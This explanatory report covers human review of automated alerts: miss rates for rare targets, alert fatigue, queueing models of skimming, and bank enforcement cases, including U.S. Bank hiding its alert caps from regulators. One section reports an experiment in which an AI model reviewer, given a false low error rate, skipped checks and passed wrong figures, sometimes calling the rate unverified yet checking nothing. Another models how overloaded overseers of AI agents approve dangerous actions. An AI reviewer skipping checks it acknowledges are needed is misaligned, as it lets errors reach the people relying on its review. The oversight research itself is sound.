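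The effect also seems to occur in real work. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 healthy ones into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service. At that pace, cancers still made up only about 1% of what the 14 radiologists read. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers.

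The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible to someone who expected to find them. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be due to chance.

The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a test, so the rarity of cancer was not the only difference between the two settings. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. A comparison that varied only rarity would be very hard to run, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer.

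If the same miss rates applied to the invented bank's 800 true alerts a month, analysts would wrongly close 240 at the higher rate and 96 at the lower one. Nobody knows whether they do, and there are reasons for doubt. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, perhaps because its task was easy. Caruso and colleagues found that small studies reported the most extreme shifts, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished. Few of the experiments tested prevalence below 1%.

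The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every answer whether they were right, probably because repeated confirmation that there was no target taught them not to expect one. Bank analysts rarely learn whether an alert they closed involved a crime, so the shift may be smaller for them than in the laboratory.

Without feedback, the effect can reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories while one category became rarer. People who weren't told whether their answers were correct widened that category and began to include items they would earlier have left out. Deciding whether an account looks suspicious is arguably closer to sorting than to searching an image, so some analysts who see few real crimes might start reporting odd but harmless behaviour. A bank has to measure its own analysts' decisions to know which way they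 have drifted.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, based on 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. If that is right, breaks and shorter shifts might help, but if the main cause is a shift in how much evidence people demand, a rested analyst would make much the same mistakes. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that researchers have reported the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and that it has proved hard to reduce.

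### Repeated alerts

"Alert fatigue" is a loose term for people no longer responding to alerts because they receive so many. It could refer to having too much work overall or to receiving too many alerts that contain no new information. Researchers can separate the two using doctors' computer systems, which record each warning and what the doctor did about it.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians from 2010 to 2013. The clinicians' decision support system showed them drug warnings and reminders about recommended care. About a quarter of the drug warnings and a third of the reminders repeated one the clinician had already received for the same patient that year.

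Each additional reminder in a visit reduced the likelihood that clinicians would accept an alert by 30%, and each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats reduced it by 10%. Clinicians' total amount of work, such as the number of patients, had no detectable effect. Nor did they gradually lose interest in newly introduced reminders, as they would have done if exposure over time alone were the problem.

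These findings are associations in past records, and a clinician who dismisses an alert may be right to do so. Still, they suggest that repeated alerts could reduce analysts' attention even at a bank with enough staff. Most bank systems raise alerts for each account, so a food-stall owner's weekend takings could set off several at once, and the same pattern could return every month. An analyst who has cleared it five times has good reason to skim the sixth alert, but that habit would also help a launderer who has passed several reviews.

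### Too little time

The effect of time pressure is harder to isolate, because people who are short of time usually also have more cases, more repeats and more interruptions. The EDPS cites aviation research in which time-critical work worsened automation bias, because people had less opportunity to look for evidence against the computer's answer.

The laboratory results on time pressure are less clear. People searching for rare targets sometimes answer too quickly, and can catch the mistake if they are allowed to correct their last answer. Yet Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference in the low-prevalence effect between experiments with no time limit, a limit of 8 to 12 seconds, and a limit under six seconds. The rushed experiments may have used simpler images, which would hide some of the harm from time pressure. Giving people a few seconds to find a shape is also weak evidence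 of how an analyst performs with six minutes for a file that needs 20.

Courts provide a closer comparison. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, the court can give the creditor a default judgment, but it should first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests for default judgments a year in debt-collection cases. Its research attorneys have to check more than a dozen requirements for each request, and they spend an average of about four minutes on it. The case files average about 55 pages.

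Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented a judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors the creditor should have corrected first. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the grounds they audited, although six had disqualifying defects.

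This looks very much like nominal review, but the audit cannot show that the four minutes caused it. The court may also have applied some requirements less strictly than the auditors did, and no defendant was present to point out the errors. The research assistants who did the audit averaged 14 minutes a case.

### Why skimming can be a rational response

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) shows that a reviewer with no biases would still check less when busy, so psychology may not be needed to explain this behaviour. The paper models people who check work drafted by AI, but the same reasoning applies to alerts if the serious error is closing a true one.

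The reviewer takes a quick look and estimates the probability p that something is wrong. Checking for time t lowers the probability that the error survives to p × e^(−kt), where k describes how quickly checking finds errors. If a surviving error costs L and each minute of the reviewer's time costs c, the total expected cost is:

expected cost = c × t + L × p × e^(−kt)

The first minute of checking reduces the expected loss by roughly k × L × p. It is worth spending only if that exceeds c, which gives a threshold:

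check only if p > c / (k × L)

Congestion raises c, because a minute spent on one case delays every other case in the queue, and that delay does more harm as the team approaches full capacity. A busier queue therefore raises the risk threshold above which a case is worth checking. It also shortens the checks that are still made, because the reviewer stops once the remaining risk has fallen to that threshold.

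Suppose a minute of checking at the invented bank removes about 10% of the remaining risk, and a missed crime does as much harm as losing 1,000 minutes of an analyst's time. On a quiet day, when checking one alert doesn't delay others, it is worth checking any alert with more than a 1% chance of being true. On a busy day, when each minute of checking also causes delays as harmful as losing two more minutes, the threshold rises to 3%. The average alert has a 1.6% chance of being true, so it is worth a proper check on a quiet day but only a glance on a busy one.

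The most worrying result is that reviewers can become less willing to check a case when cases get riskier. Bartolucci and Vivo compare two workloads with the same number of arriving drafts, one of which contains more drafts that look dangerous. Those drafts take longer to check, which lengthens the queue and makes reviewers' time more valuable. The probability of error above which a draft is checked therefore rises from about 0.11 to 0.33, so a reviewer would check a draft with a one-in-five chance of error under the first workload but approve it unchecked under the second. In a bank, a surge in fraud could have the same effect, with analysts checking less just as more of their alerts are true.

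Bartolucci and Vivo's model is purely theoretical, and they did not test it on people. It assumes that reviewers can estimate the risk from a quick look and correctly weigh the time a full review takes against the harm of a missed crime. Skimming is also rational in the model only for a given number of staff. The bank decides how many analysts to hire and may bear little of the harm that a missed crime does to others, so skimming can be an analyst's sensible response to the bank hiring too few people. If the model is roughly right, telling analysts to concentrate harder will achieve little, because careful review will still take time they need for other work.

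### An experiment on AI reviewers

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested a related prediction, that reviewers check less when they expect fewer errors, using AI models rather than people as reviewers. Each instance of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 received a short financial brief and could check the brief's figures by looking up nine lines in company filings. The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each error that reached the client as ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

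In the main comparison, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, the model made at least one lookup in every review and let no wrong figures through. When they gave a rate of 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, made none in 29 of 40 reviews, and let wrong figures through in 22.5% of the briefs.

The model corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so all the damage came from failing to look up such a line. A warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified did not help. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that warning, the model described the rate as unverified but checked nothing.

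Given the false figure, skipping the check had the lower expected penalty under the instructions, so the result shows a model following the arithmetic in its prompt. It is not direct evidence about people, who are not given an exact penalty for each mistake. It is more relevant to banks that use AI models for a first review of alerts. Such a bank might accurately tell the model that 98% of alerts are false, and the model could reasonably classify most of them as not worth opening.

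### When sending more cases to a reviewer makes things worse

If a reviewer's accuracy falls as the workload grows, then beyond some point more oversight reduces safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this for AI agents that act on a computer. Software lets some actions go ahead and sends others to a person for approval. In the model, the safest policy is to send the reviewer many actions but not all of them. If the software sends very few, dangerous actions go through unseen, but a reviewer who has to check every action becomes exhausted and begins to approve dangerous ones.

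This result depends on reviewer fatigue, which Turan assumes rather than measures. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set number of cases and then gets steadily worse. A different fatigue curve would give a different best policy, and if fatigue were mild enough, sending everything to the reviewer could still be safest. An extra alert does net harm only if, by taking attention from other alerts, it makes the reviewer miss more true cases than it adds.

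Turan also restricts the argument to judgements that lack a clear right answer, and excludes bank fraud, where the truth about a payment usually comes out eventually. Money laundering seems closer to the cases Turan covers, since a bank seldom finds out whether a customer it cleared was a criminal.

### Workloads and targets in public agencies

In field cases, these pressures act together. In Poland's job centres, heavy workloads were only one obstacle to overriding the algorithm that sorted job seekers, so more time would have solved only part of the problem. The EDPS reports that advisers also had too little training, and that the way the system presented its results made it hard to judge whether they suited the person concerned. Some managers discouraged overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

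Robodebt, the Australian debt-notice scheme, shows how a target can have the same effect as a long queue. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the target gives an employee more reason to save time on each notice, even when few arrive. A bank that rewards analysts for the number of alerts they close would create the same incentive, and dismissing an alert as harmless is usually the fastest way to close it.

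Reviewers also respond to what they think their employer wants. The EDPS describes experiments that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests openly. The experiments did not vary workload, but they are among the few that involve financial decisions. They suggest that giving analysts more time would not be enough if they believe their bank would rather not lose a customer.

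### When software makes reviewers better

Software suggestions can also improve review. After their audit of the Los Angeles court, Worledge and colleagues built an AI assistant that checks a debt case against seven legal requirements. For each requirement, it recommends an answer and highlights the supporting passages in the case file. They then trained 66 law students to review cases and gave the assistant to a randomly chosen group of them. Each student had 12 cases and up to ten minutes for each.

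Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest where the evidence was spread across many pages. For example, the assistant reduced errors by 62% and review time by 30% when students checked whether the records supported the balance owed. The students' task is closer to a bank analyst's work than reading a mammogram is, since they were comparing payment dates, balances and addresses across account records.

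The students accepted some wrong recommendations that unaided students would have caught, but they rejected most of the assistant's mistakes. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, though these differences could be due to chance.

Two features probably explain why the result is so much better than in the mammography experiments. First, the assistant was right 87–98% of the time, depending on the requirement, while the simulated mammography system was right on 28 (70%) of the 40 images after the training set. Second, the students could quickly check a recommendation against the highlighted passage. In Bartolucci and Vivo's terms, the highlighting helps students find errors faster, which lowers the threshold at which a check is worthwhile.

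The evidence on missed defects is weaker than the evidence on overall accuracy. Most of the files met most of the requirements, so a student could score well while missing the few defects. Students caught 94% of cases where the creditor had asked for more than its original complaint allowed when they used the assistant, compared with 61% without it, but there were only 18 such cases. They did worse with the assistant on defects in the debtor's address, by one case. The most common defect affected about 16% of the reviews, roughly ten times the share of true alerts at the invented bank.

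The students also had more than twice as long per case as the court's own staff. Worledge and colleagues think a shorter limit might hurt unaided reviewers more, because they would not have time to search the whole file. They also think the time saved could shrink or disappear if both groups used all the time allowed.

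## How banks have fitted alerts to staff: caps and backlogs

Outsiders rarely learn how a bank copes when it has more alerts than its analysts can assess. The best records come from enforcement cases, in which regulators can read a bank's emails and make it re-examine old transactions. U.S. Bank limited its alerts to the number its investigators could handle, while the payments company Block let alerts wait, sometimes for more than a year. These cases show how each practice worked and how it led to missed or late reports, but not how common either practice is, because regulators tend to pursue the firms they suspect most.

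### U.S. Bank's alert caps

In 2012 U.S. Bank had over $340 billion in assets and about 30 people investigating money-laundering alerts. Two documents from February 2018 describe how the bank handled its alerts with that number of staff: FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), and a statement of facts that the bank's parent company agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice in return for a deferred prosecution.

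From 2004 the bank monitored transactions with a commercial program called SearchSpace, which raised alerts in two ways. A scoring tool rated each transaction every month by how unusual it was for that customer. The bank later added 22 rules, called queries, that checked for particular signs of suspicious activity.

On its vendor's recommendation, the scoring tool was limited from the start to a fixed number of alerts a month, instead of raising an alert for every transaction above a set score. Although the bank was growing, it cut the limit from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009. Its usual explanation was that investigators would find more by working on alerts from the queries. That is a good reason to move investigators from the scoring tool to the queries, but the bank also capped the six queries that produced the most alerts. Investigators reviewed every alert from the remaining queries,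 which generally produced few.

Employees noted as early as 2005 that staffing levels increasingly determined these limits, and called this a "risk item". In December 2009 the bank's anti-money-laundering officer wrote to the chief compliance officer, projecting that SAR filings for the year would be 47% higher than in 2007 and law enforcement inquiries 123% higher, while staff had grown by 15.6%. The anti-money-laundering officer described the team as "stretched dangerously thin" and asked for a meeting about hiring. Nobody answered, so the officer wrote again in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two more investigators.

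The gap was widest for wire transfers, where the bank chose which alerts to investigate through a process it called "triage". In June 2013 its wire report flagged more than 57,000 customers, some possibly counted twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them, or less than 0.2%. At 20 minutes each, reviewing all 57,000 would have taken about 158 analysts a full month, so the bank probably needed better rules as well as more staff. It had no written procedure for choosing which customers to review until its regulator asked about the process in April 2014, so it would have had difficulty showing that it had picked the riskiest ones.

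Under another rule, once the queries had raised an alert on an account, they could not raise another on it for 90 days. U.S. Bank applied this rule however suspicious the new activity looked, and whether or not the first alert had led to a SAR. If an analyst had cleared a March alert about a food-stall owner's cash deposits, the queries would have raised no alert on a string of large transfers abroad in April. The rule's aim is understandable, since repeated alerts take up reviewers' time and seem to dull their attention. US guidance summarised by the FFIEC also lets banks review continuing suspicious activity at 90-day intervals, but that applies to activity they have already reported.

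A limited review of three queries in 2013 found that the 90-day rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. FinCEN doesn't define "productive" there, but a consultant who later tested the caps used it for activity with no reasonable explanation.

### Testing below the threshold

From at least 2007 the bank had a way to find out what its caps were hiding, called below-threshold testing. Suppose a query ranks customers by how much cash they deposit in a month, and investigators see only those above $50,000. The test then has four steps:

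1. A tester takes a sample of customers just under the line, for example 50 who deposited between $45,000 and $50,000.
2. Investigators review these customers as they would review ordinary alerts.
3. The tester counts how many of the reviews lead to a SAR.
4. If many do, the bank lowers the threshold to $45,000 and samples the next band down, until the rate falls to a level it can defend.

If one of the 50 reviews leads to a SAR, the threshold is probably reasonable, because customers further down the list should be even less suspicious. If 18 do, the bank is missing many reports. With 200 customers in that band, that rate would mean about 72 missing reports a month.

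U.S. Bank sampled cases that fell outside its alert thresholds by less than 10%. By October 2009 investigators had reviewed 47 of them, and 17 had led to a SAR. The officer's memo put this at 26%, but it is 36%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 50%. Even at 24%, the cases U.S. Bank discarded were apparently more likely to lead to a SAR than the alerts that analysts at other banks reviewed. The rate for those alerts was about 4% at the 19 large US banks and 14% in EY's figures for retail banking, which was most of U.S. Bank's business.

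The results got worse. In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests reported that SAR rates over the previous year had averaged between 30% and 80% on the four queries tested, and FinCEN gives an overall average of 50%. Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank didn't have enough investigators to handle more alerts, and in April 2012 it ended the testing instead.

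According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the bank stopped the tests mainly because they kept finding suspicious activity that it lacked the resources to address. The committee's minutes recorded a different reason, that most customers whose activity deserved a SAR would eventually rise above the threshold and investigators would review them then. The employee who had suggested this argument admitted that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half the customers had crossed the threshold. The argument would have been poor even if most had crossed, because a bank that has grounds to report a customer cannot wait to see whether the customer's deposits grow.

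Below-threshold testing checks whether the threshold is in the right place, but a bank needs seeded cases to check its analysts. The testing also can't find a crime that none of the bank's rules cover. A 50% SAR rate doesn't mean that half the customers were criminals, although overworked investigators had little reason to exaggerate how much more work there was.

### Keeping the caps from the regulator

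U.S. Bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had repeatedly warned it against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff. During reviews in 2008 and 2010, the OCC received documents that gave monthly alert targets and the results of below-threshold tests. But bank officials withheld the fact that staffing determined the targets, even when examiners asked how the bank managed alerts. Without that explanation, a target of 500 alerts a month looks like an ordinary software setting.

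According to the U.S. Department of Justice, employees kept that explanation out of the records. The person who wrote the committee's minutes left out the real reason for ending the tests, partly because the OCC could ask to see the minutes. In 2013 newly hired compliance officers drafted a presentation for the chief executive that listed the alert caps among the bank's weaknesses, and a more senior colleague removed the references to caps. That year the former anti-money-laundering officer told another manager that the programme was an effort to use "smoke and mirrors" on the OCC.

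The bank also avoided the independent check of SearchSpace that the OCC had recommended. The employee who managed the software wrote a validation of it twice a year, and a colleague signed the document to confirm that it made sense. The manager told this colleague that regulators would probably force the bank to hire outside auditors eventually, at a cost of at least tens of thousands of dollars, but that "until we are forced to go there", the signature would be enough.

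In 2014, a new OCC examiner who had once worked at the bank found evidence that it was restricting alerts. That June, the bank hired outside lawyers to investigate.

### What the look-back reviews found

Regulators often make a bank do a look-back review, in which it runs old transactions through corrected settings and investigates the resulting alerts. U.S. Bank re-examined 1.7 billion account transactions, along with smaller sets of cash and money-transfer records. The reviews produced 24,179 new alerts, from which the bank filed 2,121 late SARs covering about $719 million.

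| Gap in monitoring | Periods re-examined | Late SARs | Value reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert caps | Six-month periods between July 2012 and June 2014 | 987 | Over $220 million |
| Queries (separate review) | September 2015 to February 2016 | 541 | Over $90 million |
| High-risk customers and cash services | Two periods between May 2014 and April 2015 | 162 | Over $380 million |
| Money transfers at branches, many for non-customers | January to June 2014 | 431 | Over $12 million |

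The first two reviews, which FinCEN groups under alert suppression, account for 72% of the late reports but only about 44% of the money. Reports on the high-risk customers were few but averaged more than $2 million each. The number of missed alerts can therefore be a poor measure of how much money went unexamined.

About 9% of the look-back alerts led to a SAR, compared with 50% in the bank's own tests. The two figures are compatible, because the tests covered only the cases closest to the cutoff on four queries, while the look-backs covered other gaps in monitoring and probably reached much further down the rankings. Around 2014, an outside consultant sampled 68 accounts that the queries had flagged but the caps had excluded, and could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them (38%). The bank had measured a similar rate, 36%, five years earlier.

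An ordinary review might have produced fewer than the 2,121 reports, since a bank under investigation has a strong incentive to report doubtful cases. But each look-back covered only about six months, and the caps had been in place for at least five years.

By 2018 U.S. Bank had spent more than $200 million on improvements, and 228 of its employees had duties that included investigating alerts, more than seven times the earlier number. The increase roughly indicates how short of staff the bank had been, although some of the 228 probably did other work too.

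The bank's parent agreed to forfeit $528 million, FinCEN set a penalty of $185 million, and the OCC set one of $75 million. These amounts overlap because the forfeiture also counted towards FinCEN's penalty. Bethencourt, in *FinCEN Fines Former Compliance Executive for AML Failures*, puts the total at more than $613 million.

If 200 extra investigators had each cost the bank $100,000 a year, the total over five years would have been $100 million, less than a sixth of what it paid. But a bank that expected regulators to catch one such case in ten would still have expected to save money by not hiring them.

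### The penalty on Michael LaFontaine

In 2020 FinCEN also fined an individual, Michael LaFontaine, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. He had been U.S. Bank's chief operational risk officer. According to FinCEN, two subordinates had told him they believed the caps made the monitoring system inadequate, and staff had sent memos about the overstretched team. FinCEN's director, Kenneth Blanco, said that subordinates and regulators had both warned him that capping alerts was "dangerous and ill-advised".

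The penalty fell on someone who could have changed the caps and the staffing. This fits the argument of Sterz and colleagues that people without the power or the information to intervene are not morally responsible for the outcome. An investigator at U.S. Bank could not have reported a customer for whom the software never raised an alert.

ACFCS, an association of financial-crime specialists, reported a view that the sanction might be illegal, because technically only anti-money-laundering officers and the board are accountable for gaps in a bank's programme. US rules do require a bank to name a person responsible for day-to-day compliance. But in its case against U.S. Bank, FinCEN held that naming an officer isn't enough if that person lacks the authority, resources or time to do the job. The bank's officer had twice asked in writing for more staff. If accountability stopped at the compliance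 officer, the executives who control the budget could refuse such requests at no risk to themselves.

ACFCS also called the penalty rare. A single fine that came six years after the OCC's examiner found the caps is probably not enough to change how most executives think about staffing.

### Block's backlog

Block runs Cash App, a service for sending money and buying Bitcoin that had about 54 million monthly active accounts by mid-2023. Block's failure was easier to see because the alerts stayed in the queue. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* (2025), its backlog grew from about 18,000 unreviewed alerts in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020.

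The department attributes the backlog partly to Block's failure to forecast how many alerts its new customers would generate or how many staff it would need to review them. Block also introduced new monitoring tools, which generated more alerts. Better detection can therefore make review worse if a firm does not hire enough analysts to handle the extra alerts.

The shortfall may have been fairly small at first. If the backlog took two years to grow by 151,000, about 6,300 more alerts arrived each month than analysts closed. If Block's analysts could each assess 360 alerts a month, like those at the invented bank, 18 more of them would have kept the backlog level. Clearing 169,000 alerts afterwards would take 18 analysts about two years, not counting the work on new alerts. Block's alerts may have needed more or less time than that, but delay would still have added to the work.

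Block's account rules probably added to the load, because a customer could open several accounts with different email addresses and phone numbers. One SAR covered 91 people who held 16,811 accounts between them.

Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days from an alert to recommend for or against a SAR. When the department examined filings from February 2021 to September 2022, it found that an average of 70 days passed before a case investigation began. Block filed SARs an average of 129 days after the alert, and filed some more than a year after. Suspicious activity could continue on the platform in the meantime.

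Block paid $40 million and accepted an independent monitor, who had to assess whether its changes would prevent another backlog. The department credited Block with adding compliance staff and spending heavily to clear the backlog. The Pennsylvania Department of Banking and Securities' *DoBS Joins $80 Million Settlement Against Block, Inc.'s Cash App* describes a separate settlement over Block's money-laundering controls.

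Reviewing a fraud complaint late can cause harm that a later report cannot repair. In July 2026 several states announced another settlement, this time over fraud against Cash App users. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings announces $45 million multistate settlement with Block Inc* (2026) alleges that Block failed to investigate unauthorised transactions and that delays made it impossible for victims to get their money back.

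New York's examiners could count the alerts in Block's backlog and calculate how long each had waited. U.S. Bank's cap kept the unreviewed cases from becoming alerts, so finding them required rerunning more than a billion transactions. A manager who worries mainly about what an examiner will see therefore has a reason to prefer a cap to a backlog.

### Alerts closed without a reason

A bank can also fail to review its alerts properly without a cap or a backlog. In May 2025 the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, fined the online bank bunq €2.6 million for poor monitoring of four high-risk customers between January 2021 and May 2022. Its decision, *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V* (2025), describes many alerts that analysts dismissed as not unusual, mostly with no reasoning or with reasoning that the central bank could not follow.

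One of the four was a flower trader whose customer profile gave an expected volume of €20,000 to €40,000 a month. After a few months, its transactions had set off so many alerts that bunq asked it for an explanation. The trader replied that it now expected about €1.5 million a month. An analyst called this a "very high amount" but concluded that the company's connections with suppliers justified it. The analyst proposed clearing the account, and a colleague agreed.

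The analyst seems to have overlooked evidence in the file. The trader had said it bought flowers in the Netherlands, Ecuador, Kenya, Israel and Colombia, yet nearly all the main suppliers it now listed were Dutch. Its account showed no trade with suppliers or customers in the other four countries. Much of the incoming money came from Russia and Belarus, and many payments involved companies the trader had never mentioned. The central bank considered that this called for more questions, though none of it proves a crime.

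Statistics on the queue would not have shown this failure, because analysts had opened the alerts and in this case had even written to the customer. The central bank found that when bunq's analysts investigated in more depth, they usually looked only at the transaction that had raised the alert, so they did not form a picture of the customer as a whole.

The decision is weaker evidence about workload, because it concerns what analysts did with their alerts and doesn't establish that bunq had too few analysts. The central bank also chose high-risk customers whose data looked odd, so the four files don't represent bunq's ordinary work. bunq objected to the fine, arguing that it uses advanced technology and has since strengthened its systems, according to Payment Expert's *DNB fines bunq $3 million for AML monitoring failures* (2025). The central bank later ruled on the objection, and De Nederlandsche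 Bank's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025) notes that bunq could challenge that ruling in court.

Time pressure is easier to see in a case at U.S. Bank. In April 2011, the bank's software flagged cash withdrawals by the brother of Scott Tucker, who ran an illegal payday-lending business through the bank. An analyst sent questions to the local branch, where an employee replied that the relationship was valuable and that they were hesitant to contact the customer. The analyst sent the questions to another division on June 6 but, as a 30-day deadline approached, closed the alert without filing a SAR before getting an answer. The answer arrived on June 7 and did not explain the withdrawals.

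A time limit on alerts gives an analyst a reason to close a case with questions still unanswered, and this alert, once closed, would have counted as work finished on time. The U.S. Department of Justice does not state that the deadline caused the closure. A court convicted Tucker of racketeering, fraud and money laundering in 2017.

### Thresholds set by risk and thresholds set by headcount

Banks can make a serious case that fitting alerts to staff is good management. Every monitoring system needs a threshold, and any threshold will miss some crime. The FFIEC accepts that a bank cannot practically detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. Analysts could also catch more crime by properly assessing a manageable number of the most suspicious alerts than by glancing at all of them.

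A bank can't hire and train analysts in time for next week's alerts, so it should rank those alerts and start at the top. Over five years, though, the bank chooses how many analysts it has, so it shouldn't treat headcount as fixed. U.S. Bank treated it as fixed and adjusted its view of what was suspicious to match.

US examiners apply a similar standard. Under their procedures, published by the FFIEC, the volume of alerts "should not be tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels". The word "solely" allows staffing some influence. But management must document its thresholds, explain why they suit the bank's risks and test them periodically, and somebody independent must validate the system.

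A score threshold can work much like a cap if a bank sets it to fit its staff. In 2012 U.S. Bank's new anti-money-laundering officer ordered an end to the fixed number of alerts from the scoring tool. In February 2013 staff replaced it with fixed score thresholds, which they had chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month, the same number as before, which was based on the old headcount. The monthly count then ranged from 380 to 610.

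Even so, the change made it harder for managers to see a rise in suspicious activity. Suppose 500 transactions a month normally score above 90, and a new laundering ring pushes that to 1,000. With a threshold of 90, the bank gets 1,000 alerts and a backlog that managers can see. With a cap of 500, it still gets 500 alerts, because the effective cut-off rises to perhaps 95. The bank doesn't investigate the other 500 transactions, though it would have investigated them a month earlier, and no figure on a manager's screen changes.

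The most useful evidence comes from cases just below the threshold. If the threshold reflects risk, they should be less worth reviewing than the cases above it. Regulators have not set an acceptable SAR rate for these cases, but a bank can compare it with the rate above the threshold. A bank that reviews 25 alerts for each SAR it files can hardly claim that cases below the threshold aren't worth reviewing if every second or third would lead to a SAR. The bank's response to such a result is also evidence. U.S. Bank stopped measuring, but a bank could instead lower the threshold, hire people or improve the ranking. If it can do none of these quickly, it could at least record the gap and keep measuring.

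A threshold can also lack a basis in risk when there is no shortage of staff. Block's system alerted on a Bitcoin transfer only when more than 1% of the receiving wallet's exposure was to wallets connected with terrorism, and blocked it automatically only above 10%. Any payment to a wallet connected with terrorism is illegal, and the New York State Department of Financial Services faulted Block for setting a threshold above zero without an analysis to support it. The department did not claim that Block had chosen 1% to save analysts' time. A threshold of zero would make no sense for cash deposits, most of which are lawful, but a bank still needs a reason for the number it picks.

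Sometimes a bank turns down a new type of alert because it lacks the staff to review it. In July 2010, U.S. Bank employees proposed a database that would raise an alert whenever the bank received a subpoena or similar legal demand about a customer. Examiners already expected banks to review a customer's account after a grand jury subpoena. The employees estimated 340 alerts a month, and the anti-money-laundering officer replied that this was "not practical to take on UNTIL the staff is there". Reviewing them all would have taken one analyst if each alert took 20 minutes, or six if each took two hours.

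## What the law requires of human oversight

None of the main EU, UK or US rules on human review limits how many alerts one person may handle or sets a minimum time for each. Legislators have used words such as "effective", "meaningful" and "adequate", which leave regulators and courts to decide when a team is too small. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed provisions on human oversight, but most bank monitoring falls outside them. Banks must still follow data protection law, which protects customers whom a system flags, and anti-money-laundering law, which is mainly meant to help detect crime.

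### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. It binds the provider, which supplies the system, more than the deployer, which uses it.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". If a fraud model scores payments at three in the morning, its design must therefore allow someone to oversee it at that hour. But the paragraph concerns what the design makes possible, so having no one on the night shift does not make the design defective.

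Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This includes risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that can result from predictable human behaviour. One could argue that this covers understaffing, because a provider whose instructions assume 20 minutes per alert should have foreseen the problem if its customers predictably allow six. Nobody can test that argument in court until the rules apply.

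Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The number of alerts is surely part of the context of use, so this requirement is probably the best basis in the text for arguing that oversight must increase with alert volume. The provider can build the measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, a provider could add a warning for when alerts arrive faster than reviewers close them.

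Paragraph 4 lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". A shortage of time affects them very unevenly:

| What the person must be able to do | Effect of too many alerts |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it for faults | Someone rushing through single alerts is unlikely to notice that a rule has started to misfire |
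| Remain aware of automation bias | Possibly none, since a hurried reviewer can know that they are relying too much on a score |
| Interpret the output correctly | A score means little to someone with no time to open the customer's file |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation" | Impossible for an alert nobody opens or a payment that has already gone |
| Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure | Little, as long as somebody has the authority to press it |

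The power to override is the hardest requirement to meet when the queue is crowded, because "any particular situation" seems to include every alert. But the provider's duty is to supply a system that people can override, and software with a working override button arguably meets that duty however long the queue becomes.

Article 14's only numerical requirement is in paragraph 5, which covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. The rule sets no minimum time for each check, so a team that has to check every match twice, with no extra staff, has half as much time for each check.

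### What the deployer must do

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". "Support" is the most likely of these terms to cover staffing and time. One could reasonably say that an analyst who has six minutes to review a file that needs 20 lacks it.

The next paragraph preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. A bank with too few people to carry out those measures at all might cite this freedom, but it would be a weak defence because the freedom concerns how to carry them out.

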